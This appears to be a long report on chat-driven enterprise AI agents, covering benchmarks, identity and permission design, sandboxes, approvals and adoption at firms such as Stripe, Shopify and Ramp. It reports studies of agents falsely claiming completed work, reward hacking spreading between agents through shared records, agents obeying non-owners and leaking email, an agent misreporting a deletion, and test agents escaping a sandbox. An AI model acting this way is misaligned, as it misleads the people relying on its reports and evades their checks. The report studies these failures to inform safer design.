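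Some of the failures were strange. One agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and ended the task without contacting that person. Others couldn't close a welcome message that covered a web page. Another couldn't find the right person in the chat program, so it changed a different user's name to that person's.

### Better tools, newer models

The web browser was part of the problem. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) adapted the same 175 tasks so that agents could call the company's systems directly through MCP. It compared agents that used a browser, agents that used a search function to find tools among more than 18,000, and agents that were given a short list of the right tools for each task.

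| Model | Browser | Finds its own tools | Given the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0% | 27.4% | 36.0% |

This gives some outside support to Stripe's policy of starting each minion with a few well-chosen tools. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues looked at tasks that GPT-4.1 could do when given the right tools but not when it had to search for them. In a third of these failures, it found a tool that looked relevant and departed from its instructions. For example, when asked to send somebody a private message, it posted in a channel and tagged them. GPT-5 scored only about two points lower when it had to search, so a short list of tools may help less as models improve.

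The experiment also included 17 new tasks in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The three best models each completed 9 of the 10 that needed a single action, but only 1 of the 7 that involved work such as repairing a broken application. They assumed the most common cause without checking, made half of the repair, or didn't test whether it had worked. Seven tasks is a small sample, and all of these models are now more than a year old.

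Current models have nearly solved simple office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) returns to a 2024 benchmark of 690 tasks involving email, a calendar, customer records, website statistics and a project board. The best score rose from 43% for GPT-4 to 97.7% for Claude Fable 5. Harmful side effects, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks to 1.9%. Some of the rise in scores does not reflect better models, since corrections to the benchmark alone raised GPT-4's score by eight points. The answers have also been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

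Styles and Miller conclude that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways, but their own figures point the other way. Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 of the 690 tasks, and about 13 of those failures had a harmful side effect. For GPT-4, fewer than half did. Failures have become much rarer, but when a current agent does fail, it is more likely to have changed something it shouldn't have. (The definition of harm is broad and includes booking an unnecessary meeting.)

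Other benchmarks are far from solved. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 email and productivity scenarios at Microsoft. The best passed 33.5%. Of its tool calls, 99.7% ran without an error, but an agent can use every tool correctly and still send a reply that doesn't address the request.

*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which covers general tools rather than a simulated company, counts a task as solved only if the agent succeeds in all three attempts. The best of 24 models solved 51% of 750 tasks. An employee who asks once would see a success rate between 51% and about 80%. The rate would be 51% if the model always solved some tasks and never solved the others, and about 80% if it had the same chance on every task (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

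### Which failures remain

Agents have mostly stopped making mechanical mistakes. In WorkBench, the best models no longer book an occupied calendar slot or update the wrong event, and they almost never invent an email address. Agents that use direct tools also avoid the problems with web pages. But frontier models still sometimes treat the first five search results as the complete list, or act when a request's condition isn't met. One model was asked to book a meeting with a colleague if he had overdue tasks. It booked the meeting even though his tasks were due that day and not yet overdue.

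Agents still have difficulty with work that involves several people and systems. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) gave agents separate roles and permissions in different departments. The agents could often do their own part, but had trouble sending work to the right place, passing on the context and coordinating the final steps. *SlackBench* (2026) has 140 tasks modelled on projects in Slack, GitHub and Google Docs. The agents tested on it repeatedly failed to check an answer against all the evidence or to notice that a question rested on a false premise. An agent would make the second mistake if it accepted the theory about accented names and looked only for the best way to handle accents.

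Agents also still report work they haven't done. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, ran 19 current models in simulated companies with ten business systems, including Slack, Jira and Salesforce. Each of the 41 tasks contained something that could lead an agent to act wrongly. Of 2,304 runs that produced an answer, 40% contained a violation. The most common violation was a false claim about an action or a record. Typically, the software rejected a change and returned a message that nothing had been changed, but the agent then told a customer or colleague that the change was done.

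Every task was a trap of some kind and the software blocked every change, so the 40% figure does not estimate how often agents misbehave at work. Agents have fewer occasions to make a false report when their changes normally succeed. The comparison between models is more useful. GPT-6 Astra and Amazon's Nova Pro were both among the four models with the fewest violations, at 22 to 24% of runs, but GPT-6 Astra did the task correctly in 88 of its 123 runs and Nova Pro in only 30. A firm that chose an agent only for its low violation rate could end up with one that does very little.

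In one task, which resembles a chat agent's daily work, a user asked for the status of a support ticket and told the agent to check two Slack channels first. The ticket system listed the ticket as solved, but planted Slack messages said that somebody had reopened it. In 47 of 57 runs, the agent reported the ticket as open. The wording of the request partly explains this, since it directed the agent to Slack for the latest news, and at many firms the chat is more current than the ticket. However, the ticket's history showed no reopening, and Claude Opus 5.5 checked it and answered correctly all three times.

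### How cheating spreads between agents

Most benchmarks test one agent at a time, but a company's agents read each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when some of that work is dishonest. Vaid preregistered the design and analysis of the study's 17 experiments, which involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Five of the six commercial models came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic.

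Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid gave each agent a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. If the test required 2 + 2 to equal 5, for instance, a cheating program would return 5 for those inputs and add correctly otherwise. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

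Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each member's code. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated. A further experiment traced this to one sentence in the instructions explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents given an empty team record but not the sentence.

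In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated if the record showed them a cheat that had been labelled "accepted", and 4% did if it showed them only honest work. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. The teams had produced these cheats themselves, and a problem that tempts one agent is likely to tempt its teammates too. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record, so that chance and not the problem determined who saw one:

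| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

A single accepted cheat produced a large effect in all three. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test.

Rejecting the cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

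Agents may copy the cheat because the label acts as permission, or because the cheat shows them a method that works. They copied the same code much more often when the record called it accepted, which supports the first explanation. But most also copied a cheat marked as rejected, which supports the second, since a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. Both reasons probably matter, so a firm would do better to remove a rejected cheat from view than just to label it, though Vaid has not tested removal.

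Cheating could carry over to another task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record, 70% cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, even though the new problem's record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared without the earlier conversation.

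The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. In the networks that worked on a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. How far cheating spreads evidently depends heavily on the task, but two problems are too few to show which tasks are vulnerable.

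Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating if they came early and in the right place. A warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18, but a similar note in the shared record made almost no difference. After a warning in the chat, 82% of agents still cheated if the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, compared with 20% if it had no label.

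### What this means for shared channels

Agents in a company can find each other's work in chat threads, channel notes and code. Suppose an agent makes the French export test pass by treating the amount 12,50 as a special case, and a hurried reviewer merges the change. The next agent that works on exports finds the trick in code the company has accepted, much like the label in Vaid's record. Shopify's reuse of transcripts could spread such a trick further if the overnight review mistook it for a good technique.

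Cheating would probably be less common in a company than in these experiments. Most real tests are correct, so an honest agent can usually pass them. If 10 of 1,000 tasks had a faulty test, a cheating rate of 7% on those tasks would produce about one cheat, and a rate of 96% would produce nearly ten. Ten cheats would be only 1% of all tasks, though they would all be in code that nobody had tested properly. A company's agent can also ask a person whether the test is wrong. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so those can't show how often one appears on its own at work.

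The results also depend heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 80% of the agents and was the only model in the first 14 experiments, including the networks. Claude's clean record may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A firm would have to repeat the test with its own model and instructions.

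Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes tests the agent can't see. A hidden test that used another amount would catch the special case for 12,50.

### Agents that take orders from several people

A shared chat agent also has to decide whose instructions to follow. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) put six agents on chat servers and gave them email accounts and their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

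The agents were poor at distinguishing their owners from other people. They carried out most requests from non-owners that didn't look openly harmful, even when the request didn't benefit the owner, and some disclosed private emails in doing so. They refused some of the more suspicious requests, and several attempts to manipulate them failed.

The agents' reports about their own work were also unreliable. In one case, someone other than an agent's owner asked it to delete an email that contained a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so it reset its own mail program and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the mail provider's server, where the owner could see it, and the agent had lost access to its mail.

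Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do. They used early, buggy software and gave the agents far more freedom than most companies would, including the ability to rewrite their own instructions. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, and newer ones may do better. But Sadon and colleagues found false reports in all 19 of the models they tested in October, so at least that problem has persisted beyond the early software.

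Other researchers have built benchmarks to test how agents handle authority. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives an agent conflicting instructions from up to ten users and tells it how much authority each one has. *Org-Agent* (2026) describes a test in which the agent must give authorised users access to a protected resource and keep everyone else out. The test scores privacy and usefulness separately, because an agent could get a perfect privacy score by refusing everyone.

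Slack doesn't show how much authority each person has over a task. When the support employee, her manager and an engineer from another team disagree about the French export, the right person to follow depends on the subject. The engineer may know best how to write the amounts, while the manager decides whether the repair is urgent. An agent that perfectly follows a stated ranking of people could therefore still listen to the wrong one.

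### What simulation leaves out

Nobody loses money or data when an agent fails in a simulated company, but an agent that recognises the test may behave differently from how it would at work. *Trilemma* (2026) simulates a company in which honesty, confidentiality and finishing the task can conflict. It uses other models to search the simulation for signs that would reveal the test, which makes recognition less likely but can't rule it out. The simulated staff also have nothing at stake, whereas a real manager with a deadline may press an agent to skip a check and may be pleased when it does.

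Simulations also contain only what somebody wrote into them. In an example from *AutoBuddy* (2026), an agent has to decide which of three AI training runs a laboratory should continue. Run B has the best result, but it used more data, and the laboratory compares only runs that used the same data, so the correct choice is Run A. The benchmark can score the answer because its designers wrote the rule down. In a real laboratory, the rule might be an unwritten habit shared by two senior engineers, and the agent could not look it up.

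Simulated colleagues can also be easier to work with than real ones. *CoworkerBench* (2026) cites research finding that simulated users can be more cooperative than real users, and that simulations of group conversations can smooth over disagreement. For example, the colleague who blames accented names might drop the theory at the first objection in a simulation but defend it for an hour in a real thread. Xu et al. checked all 41 tasks that involved simulated colleagues in an early version of TheAgentCompany and found only one run that went wrong because of how a model played its part. This shows that the models followed their scripts, but not that the scripts resembled real people.

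Real colleagues also answer late, or not at all, but in many tests a simulated colleague replies as soon as the agent asks. CoworkerBench simulates the time of day, with one task leading up to a board presentation due at 16:00. If an agent needs answers from three people, and each independently has a 70% chance of replying within an hour, it will have all three answers by then only 34% of the time. Otherwise it has to wait, ask somebody else or guess.

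## Which interface layers are needed between chat and company systems

Stripe, Shopify, Anthropic and Spotify developed their agents separately but put similar layers between the chat message and the company's systems. The table shows what each has published about the seven layers. A blank means the company's public descriptions don't settle the point.

| Layer | Stripe (minions) | Shopify (River) | Anthropic (Claude Tag) | Spotify (Honk) |
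|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request surface | Slack, command line, web page, internal tools | Public Slack channels | Slack channels and direct messages | Slack, and Fleetshift for migrations |
| Context and tools | A few of nearly 500 shared tools | Skill files, one repository, data warehouse | Whatever an administrator attaches to the channel | Prompts written in advance, later the Backstage catalogue |
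| Task record | Web page for each run | Session log that nobody rewrites | Session transcript | |
| Identity and permissions | Controls on destructive tool calls | Credentials proxy | Own accounts, access set by channel | |
| Sandbox | Devbox in the testing environment | Separate from the agent loop | One for each thread | Short list of allowed commands (2025) |
| Automatic checks | Linters and up to two CI rounds | Predicted tests, CI, AI review | The customer's own checks | Verifiers, then CI before any pull request |
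| Review and release | Two engineers, then the normal release | Reviewers and a shared merge queue | A person approves, and Claude may merge | Code owners or automatic merging |

These companies learn from each other, so the similarity is weaker evidence that the layers are needed than it would be if they had worked independently. Stripe and Spotify both tried goose, and Shopify found support for its design in an Anthropic essay. A layer could be common because it is fashionable. It is more informative to ask what goes wrong without it and whether any company manages with something else.

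### Is a chat thread enough?

A chat thread works for small requests. A Stripe engineer can start a run with an emoji, and a reviewer can check the removal of a label at a glance. An agent needs some interface for receiving requests, and chat is a popular option but not the only one. Spotify's migrations start in Fleetshift, and Stripe's flaky-test tickets have a button that starts a run.

Longer work is harder to fit into a thread. Slack built its August 2026 product, Slack Code, after its own engineers ran into this problem. Steigman and Bowman (2026) write in *Slack Code* that long agent sessions felt "cramped and noisy" in a thread, while sessions in private browser tabs hid the work from colleagues. With Slack Code, the agent opens a temporary channel for one task and links it to the original conversation.

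If the repair of the French export button gets a code channel, an engineer can open a view of the changed lines and comment on the line that writes the amount. The support employee, who can't read the code, can open a live preview with a sample export and check whether 12,50 stays in one column. According to Slack's help page, a label shows whether the agent is working, finished or waiting for somebody, and a button stops it. The agent can also send a high-stakes change to a person for approval in the channel. *Slack Code*, a separate post for developers (Hernandez, 2026), adds that colleagues without access to the development systems can review a prototype, while the agent and authorised colleagues handle the steps that need credentials.

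With earlier products, users had to leave the chat program to review an agent's changes. Anthropic's *Claude Code and Slack*, for example, describes a finished task that comes with a link to a session outside Slack. Slack Code moves much of that review into the chat program, though people may still leave it to finish the job. GitHub (2026) describes how colleagues can redirect or stop its Copilot agent in a code channel, then continue from the pull request in a terminal or code editor.

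So chat is enough for making requests, but people need somewhere else to inspect code. All four companies in the table already have such a place, even if it is only an ordinary pull request. None of this shows that the place has to be inside Slack, and Slack has a commercial reason to want it there. On its help page, Slack recommends code channels only for larger work that is too unwieldy for a thread.

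Sentry, which makes error-monitoring software, is trying a different arrangement. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) reports a November talk by Sentry's co-founder David Cramer about Junior, an agent that serves the whole company. Cramer said that Junior did far better work when people commented on a pull request than when they chatted with it. Sentry now collects Junior's questions and finished pull requests in an inbox, because human attention has become the limiting factor. Unlike a code channel, which brings together everyone involved in one task, an inbox gathers all the decisions waiting for one person. If Stripe opened a channel for each of its 1,300 merged minion changes a week, it would create 260 every working day. A reviewer could easily join too many of them, though most employees would join only a few.

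Steigman and Bowman report that over 70% of code channels open and close within a day, "from idea to merged PR". The figure comes from Slack, the seller, which doesn't say how many channels it counted, whose they were or how large the tasks were. People can also close a channel by hand, so a closed channel doesn't necessarily mean a finished task. If 72 of 100 channels closed within a day and 30 of those held abandoned work, only 42 would have produced a merged change. Slack also doesn't compare the figure with similar tasks in ordinary threads, which may well have finished just as quickly.

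### What the task record is for

A code channel archives itself when the work ends, and Slack likens the archived channel to an audit log. The archive preserves what people and the agent posted, but it may leave out commands the agent ran and files it opened. An investigator would also need the session log and the records of the connected systems.

Task records give the agent a memory. Cramer's Junior checks whether anybody has already worked on a task and loads the related transcripts. Clement Pang, who spoke at the same event about an agent system called Intent, gives agents a specification outside the context window that they can search and edit. Task records also serve as evidence when an agent deletes something and the company has to find out who asked for what and what the agent did.

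The company needs a lasting record of the agent's work so that it can resume interrupted tasks and investigate mistakes, even though the agent can finish a short task without one. The record can be a ticket, a thread or a session log, provided that the agent can't rewrite it.

### Whose authority does the agent carry?

Suppose the support employee asks in a channel of twelve people which French customers had failed exports last week, and how much each of them pays. The data warehouse holds both answers. She may read the export logs but not the prices, while the agent's own account may read both. The result depends on what the agent presents to the warehouse:

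| The agent presents | The warehouse returns | The warehouse records |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's credentials | Logs, no prices | The employee |
| Its own credentials | Logs and prices | The agent |
| A token that names both | Logs, no prices | Both |

Claude Code in Slack uses the first design, which hides the agent's part in the work. Claude Tag uses the second, which can reveal prices that the company meant to keep from the employee.

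A token that names both is a newer arrangement for agents, built on an older standard for exchanging tokens. It could handle her request like this:

1. She signs in to the company's authorisation server, the program that issues access tokens. Her token lists the agents that may act for her.
2. The agent proves its own identity to the server and asks to exchange her token for one it can use.
3. The server refuses if the agent isn't on her list. Otherwise it issues a token that names her as the subject ("sub") and the agent as the actor ("act"). The token works only for reading from the warehouse, and only for five minutes.
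4. The warehouse checks what each of them may open. It returns the logs, which both may read, and withholds the prices.
5. The warehouse records that this agent acted for this employee.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, recommends using tokens of this kind instead of having agents impersonate people. *On-behalf-of identity at machine speed*, an article by the access software vendor Oleria, explains the list in step 1 and notes that the exchange has been a stable standard for six years.

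The token only supplies the two names, so step 4 also needs a rule in the warehouse that both must have permission. If the warehouse checked only the agent's rights, it would return the prices, and the only benefit to the company would be a better log.

#### The rest of the channel

Even with that rule, the token doesn't fully solve the problem of a shared channel. South gives the example of a chief financial officer who has an agent answer questions in a channel. The officer is allowed to see salaries, so the agent can fetch them and post them in the channel for everyone to read. The same happens in our example if the officer asks for the customers' prices.

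Let A be everything the agent may open, R everything the requester may open, and M₁ to Mₙ what each of the channel's members may open. Then

may fetch = A ∩ R

may post in the channel = A ∩ M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ … ∩ Mₙ

The symbol ∩ means "only what is in both", and the requester is one of the members. The token can enforce the first line. To enforce the second, the agent's software would need the permissions of all twelve members in every system it had read. South found no standard way to do this and concluded that no popular protocol supported shared agents.

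A simpler solution is to send the officer's answer privately and let a person decide what to post. Anthropic has partly adopted this approach. When Claude uses a requester's own connections in a channel, it may hold the result for the requester to review. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude is also designed to take direction from the requester and treat other people's posts as information for the task. This protection depends on the model following that design, whereas the warehouse's rule works even if somebody has misled the agent.

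#### What critics of separate accounts get right

Identity software vendors, most of whom sell an alternative, have criticised Claude Tag's separate accounts. Oasis Security's *Claude Tag* concludes that a Slack invitation now grants access, since a new member of a channel can get warehouse data that she couldn't open herself. Tenable disagrees, because the invitation gives her no new permissions of her own and the company can restrict who may use Claude. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first matters more to a company that wants to keep the data from her.

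van Leeuwen (2026), in *On-Behalf-Of*, argues that an agent with only its own identity holds the combined permissions of everyone it serves. That overstates the case, because an administrator can grant it much less. But an agent that is supposed to do every member's work will tend towards that total, since each missing permission produces a failed request and a complaint.

Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* agrees that agents need their own identity but objects that Claude's access in a channel stays open between tasks. It also points out that the connected systems never see the requester and the agent together. The first objection is weaker because short-lived tokens would also be valid for much of the day if the agent were busy. For example, 100 tasks with five-minute tokens add up to more than eight hours. However, each token would open only what its task needed, so a thief would get much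 less from stealing one.

Sentry's agent, Junior, opens pull requests under its own name and credits the person who asked as co-author of every commit (a saved change to the code), so the history shows both names without a new kind of token. This is only a partial solution because it doesn't limit what Junior can open for a colleague. Junior has a shared account and email address, and once it has logged in to a service such as Notion, the whole company can use that service through it. Sentry keeps highly confidential work away from Junior.

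#### Where the standards bodies stand

The standards bodies largely agree that an agent should be identifiable as itself and also carry the identity of the person it acts for, if there is one. *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes agents that run with no active user and agents that carry a user's identity and intent. A chat agent may do both in one day, when it answers the support employee in the morning and runs her colleague's scheduled report at night.

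In a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), the US standards agency NIST began by asking how a person should delegate authority to an agent and how to trace the agent's actions back to human approval. It also asked how to tell whether users may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, which is close to the shared-channel problem.

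By August, NIST had firmer advice in *Back to the Future*, which recommends that agents have their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the identity of the person or system that operates them. It advises against giving an agent somebody's password or letting it run with the full rights of a person's laptop account. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines for protecting access tokens, and the series on agents continued in October with Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

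A draft published through the IETF (2026), which develops internet standards, would have systems preserve the user's identity, consider it in access decisions and record it in audit trails. The July version kept that wording, but the draft is not binding. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that agents and their users expect finer control than identity systems provide.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses to its February draft. In November, NIST's project to demonstrate agent identity in practice was still being planned. A company that starts now can use established standards when one person asks and waits for a private answer, but it has to write its own rules for a channel with twelve readers.

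Some form of identity layer is necessary, because every connected system must accept or refuse the agent's calls. Work that continues without a requester needs separate accounts. The combined token is still uncommon in chat agents, but it is the only one of the three designs that lets the warehouse check both the requester and the agent.

### Purpose-built tools, command lines and screens

An agent can reach a company's systems through connections built for agents, such as Stripe's Toolshed. It can also type the commands that engineers use, or look at a screen and click. Without any of these, it could only talk about the broken export. The dispute is over whether companies need to build connections specifically for agents.

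Command lines let agents use programs that engineers already maintain. Many of the common ones appear in models' training data, so the harness doesn't have to describe them in the context window. A command can also combine several operations, such as searching a log, counting the errors and saving the result, where a narrow tool might allow only the search.

An agent can use a system through its screens even when the system offers no other access, and it sees what a customer would see. In TheAgentCompany's simulated firm, GPT-5 scored only 4.6 percentage points lower with a browser than with the right tools, and newer models may have narrowed that gap. In a demonstration that Nuñez describes, Cognition's Devin tested its repair in Chrome on its own cloud machine, then posted screenshots and a recording. For the French export, a browser test like this would be a better final check than a tool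 that only reports whether the program returned an error.

The better argument for purpose-built tools is that they limit what an agent can do. A tool can offer "read failed exports" and nothing else, while a general database login may also permit deletion. South warns that agents that operate screens bypass the controls built into the interfaces programs normally use, and that services can hardly distinguish these agents from the user. The second problem mostly affects agents working in a user's own logged-in browser. If Junior logs in to a service under its own account, the service can at least identify and restrict that account. The restriction will often be coarse, because a website may let an account do everything its role allows.

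Purpose-built connections aren't automatically safer either. South notes that MCP originally had no authentication and that, in October 2025, MCP servers still often relied on custom code to connect to the systems behind them.

Companies can put the control below all three methods, so they don't have to choose. In Claude Tag, web requests from sandbox commands go through the same proxy as other outbound requests, except that GitHub has a separate proxy. Typed and scheduled requests both follow this path. The proxy carries only web traffic, so Claude needs a web-based connection to reach a database from the sandbox and can't use the database's native protocol.

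If the agent, Junior, runs the ordinary command for opening a pull request, Sentry's network filter can respond with instructions to use Sentry's own tool, which handles the co-author credit. This lets Junior try the command line while Sentry keeps control of how the pull request is made.

On this evidence, purpose-built tools are common but not necessary for every system. The company does need a point outside the model's control where it can refuse a call, add the credential and record what happened. It makes sense to build purpose-built tools for frequent or dangerous actions, let the agent use ordinary commands inside the sandbox, and keep screens for checking results and for systems with no better interface.

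### Sandboxes, checks and approvals

Without a sandbox, either someone must approve an unattended agent's risky commands or the agent must be allowed to run them where they can do real damage. Some designs run the agent on an employee's laptop, others on a cloud machine. NIST accepts that local agents will persist and recommends running them in a restricted harness or a tightly controlled container. Sentry moved to the cloud partly because local agents ran out of disk space and interfered with each other's network connections. Computing accounts for only about 10 to 20% of Junior's bill.

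Isolation therefore looks necessary when agents work with code unattended. Shopify also separates the agent loop from the sandbox, but this is optional, since Stripe runs both on one machine. Neither arrangement is sufficient alone, as OpenAI found when its test agents escaped through a shared service.

Automatic checks are less clearly necessary. Honk migrated many of Spotify's SQL repositories that had hardly any tests, but the owners then had to test each change by hand. A company without good automatic checks can still use agents if it has people to check the work and accepts that they will miss things. Designs also differ in what determines when a check runs. Stripe and Sentry enforce important steps in code, while Spotify moved some checking into the agent's prompt as models improved.

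Approvals fail differently, because people stop reading the requests. NIST compares agents that ask too often to attackers who send login requests until a tired user accepts one. If an employee receives 200 permission requests a week and one in 1,000 is harmful, she will see a harmful one about every five weeks. By then she will have approved roughly a thousand safe requests, and she will probably approve the harmful one too.

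South suggests that companies set limits in advance, such as a spending cap, and ask a person only about unusual or risky actions. An existing standard lets the agent send these questions to the person's own device and continue with other work while it waits. For the French export, the agent might ask nothing while it edits code in the sandbox, then ask once before it changes live data. A single request that explains the change and its consequences gives the employee a fair chance of noticing a mistake.

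### Would better models make most layers unnecessary?

Many of these layers may well be temporary. Spotify built a second model to judge Honk's changes and removed it about a year after the project began. GPT-5 did nearly as well when it had to find its own tools as when researchers gave it the right ones. Pang's system used to rely on specialised agents, but now the model decides whether to use them. At Sentry, a single agent with one set of instructions handles almost everything, and Cramer says the model, Opus 5.5, does 99% of the work.

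The layers also take a lot of work to build. A team of five has spent thousands of hours on Junior, and Cramer thinks most companies shouldn't build their own. If next year's model makes half of the scaffolding unnecessary, a company that waits won't have to build that half. On this view, firms will eventually give an agent an account, a computer and a request, much as they would a new employee.

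The comparison with an employee supports only part of this. A skilled employee doesn't need a short list of tools or a reminder to run the tests, but she still has her own account, can't open every colleague's files, and may need a second signature for a large payment. Companies impose these limits because even competent people sometimes make mistakes, lose passwords or act dishonestly, and because somebody has to answer for the result.

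Curated tools, assigned roles and many of the fixed steps in Stripe's blueprints mainly make up for the model's weaknesses. Better models will probably replace many of them, although fixed code may remain cheaper to run for routine steps. Permissions, sandboxes, records and approvals limit damage or assign responsibility. Even a perfect model couldn't determine whether the support employee may see customers' prices unless the company had recorded that rule.

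These limits can matter more as agents become more capable. NIST warns that agents may exploit weaknesses or find forgotten credentials while pursuing a task, and a more capable agent should be better at both. Companies will also give better agents more work. If the error rate falls to a tenth but the number of runs rises tenfold, the company has as many errors as before, and they may be more serious because it trusts the agent with larger tasks.

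Some layers belong partly in both groups. A reviewer who looks for coding mistakes may have less to do as models improve, but a model can't take over from a reviewer who accepts responsibility for changing how the company pays its customers. Similarly, a fixed step such as "run the linters" helps a forgetful agent, while "get a second approval before touching live data" restrains any agent. Restraints like this have to be in code or permissions because, as Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Tag* notes, instructions in a prompt aren't an enforced safeguard.

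A firm can still loosen these limits. It might let an agent that has performed well merge routine changes without review, as Spotify already does for some pull requests. But the firm needs the task records to know that the agent has performed well, and permissions to limit the exception to routine changes.

### The two stages that few companies describe

Most published workflows stop before deployment. Stripe's minions return a branch to an engineer, and Slack's 70% figure only covers work up to a merged pull request. Claude Tag may merge a change after approval, but Anthropic's public examples don't show what happens to the change in the live system. River can inspect records from Shopify's live systems, which would help it check the French exports. However, Shopify hasn't described an unattended run that deploys a repair and confirms that it worked.

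Spotify has published the most complete path between chat and company systems. Its Fleetshift tool can merge changes automatically, and another program watches each component's next deployment or run. But Spotify built these tools for scripted maintenance, and an upgrade that passed all its checks still failed in production in 2026. Amazon's Kiro acted directly on a live environment, and customers lost a service for 13 hours as a result.

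These last stages need more than a better coding model. The agent must have permission to change a live system and be able to return to the task hours or days later, when the requester may be away. It also needs a measure of success that reflects what customers experience, including problems reported late, such as a complaint about the new number format that may not arrive until the end of the month.

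Some of the parts needed for agents to release changes already exist. Pang's agents write small monitoring programs that wake them when something needs attention, such as a failed check or a missing approval. An agent could use the same method to watch for export errors after a release and withdraw the change if they rose. Booth and colleagues listed automated deployment with agents among the possible subjects for NIST's demonstration. Until companies publish results from such deployments, the evidence on agents that carry out chat requests will cover how they write changes much better than how they release them.

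## What gets harder as the firm grows: review, old systems, regulation and cost

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software and has about 1,600 staff, reports that its own agent writes three of every four pull requests it merges. At Shopify, where about 7,000 people work, its agent River coauthored one in eight. Much of this gap has explanations other than firm size, though agents may also do less for a firm as it grows.

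### Ramp's agent, Inspect

Linear, which makes Ramp's planning software, reports in its customer story *The coding agent behind 75% of Ramp’s merged PRs* that Zach Bruggeman and two colleagues at Ramp built the first version of the agent, Inspect, in two weeks. An employee can start it by replying "@Inspect, fix this" in a Slack thread, or by using a web page or browser extension. Several people can work in the same session, so a designer might build most of a new dashboard and then hand the session to an engineer.

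Each session runs in a sandbox with the databases and supporting services that an engineer would have. Every 30 minutes, Ramp saves a fresh copy of each repository with its software already installed, so a session can start work within seconds. *How Ramp built a full context background coding agent on Modal* (Workman, 2026), written for the sandbox supplier, describes this set-up. Inspect can open the application in a browser and take screenshots before and after a change. Stripe gives each minion a few tools by default, whereas Ramp wants its agent to have the same tools as an engineer, including error logs and a read-only, sanitised copy of the live database.

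Inspect can also search the specifications, customer requests and plans that Ramp has kept in Linear since 2019. For the French export button, it could start from the customer's complaint, find the specification for exports, and use that to find the code.

### Why the two shares don't isolate size

Inspect's share rose quickly. Port's *Inside Ramp's software factory* puts it at about 30% within a couple of months of the November 2025 launch of version 2, 60% in January 2026 and 75% in May. River was only about two months old when Shopify counted one in eight. The gap is smaller if we compare the agents at the same age:

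| Time since launch | Inspect at Ramp | River at Shopify |
|---|---|---|
| About two months | 30% | 12.5% |
| About six months | 75% | "probably up to about 50%" |

The last figure is Lütke's guess, and it includes pull requests that nobody merged.

The definitions differ too. Workman says in one place that Inspect "writes" over half of Ramp's merged pull requests, and in another that roughly half are "started by" it, so an engineer may have finished some of them. The early 30% covered only Ramp's frontend and backend repositories, according to InfoQ's *Ramp Builds Internal Coding Agent That Powers 30% of Engineering Pull Requests*. Shopify counted the whole company, but its staff can use any other AI tool they like, so River's share leaves out much of the AI-written code there.

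Ramp's code is also younger, since the company was founded in 2019 and Shopify in 2006. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that productivity fell before it rose when American manufacturers adopted industrial AI, and that older businesses had most of the losses. Their data are from 2017 and 2021, before agents existed, so this is only a hint. Ramp also has a reason to publicise its number, because it now invites other companies to apply for early access to Inspect (Ramp, 2026).

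Size may still matter because of what usually comes with it, such as longer review queues, code that nobody remembers writing, and stricter rules.

### The queue for review
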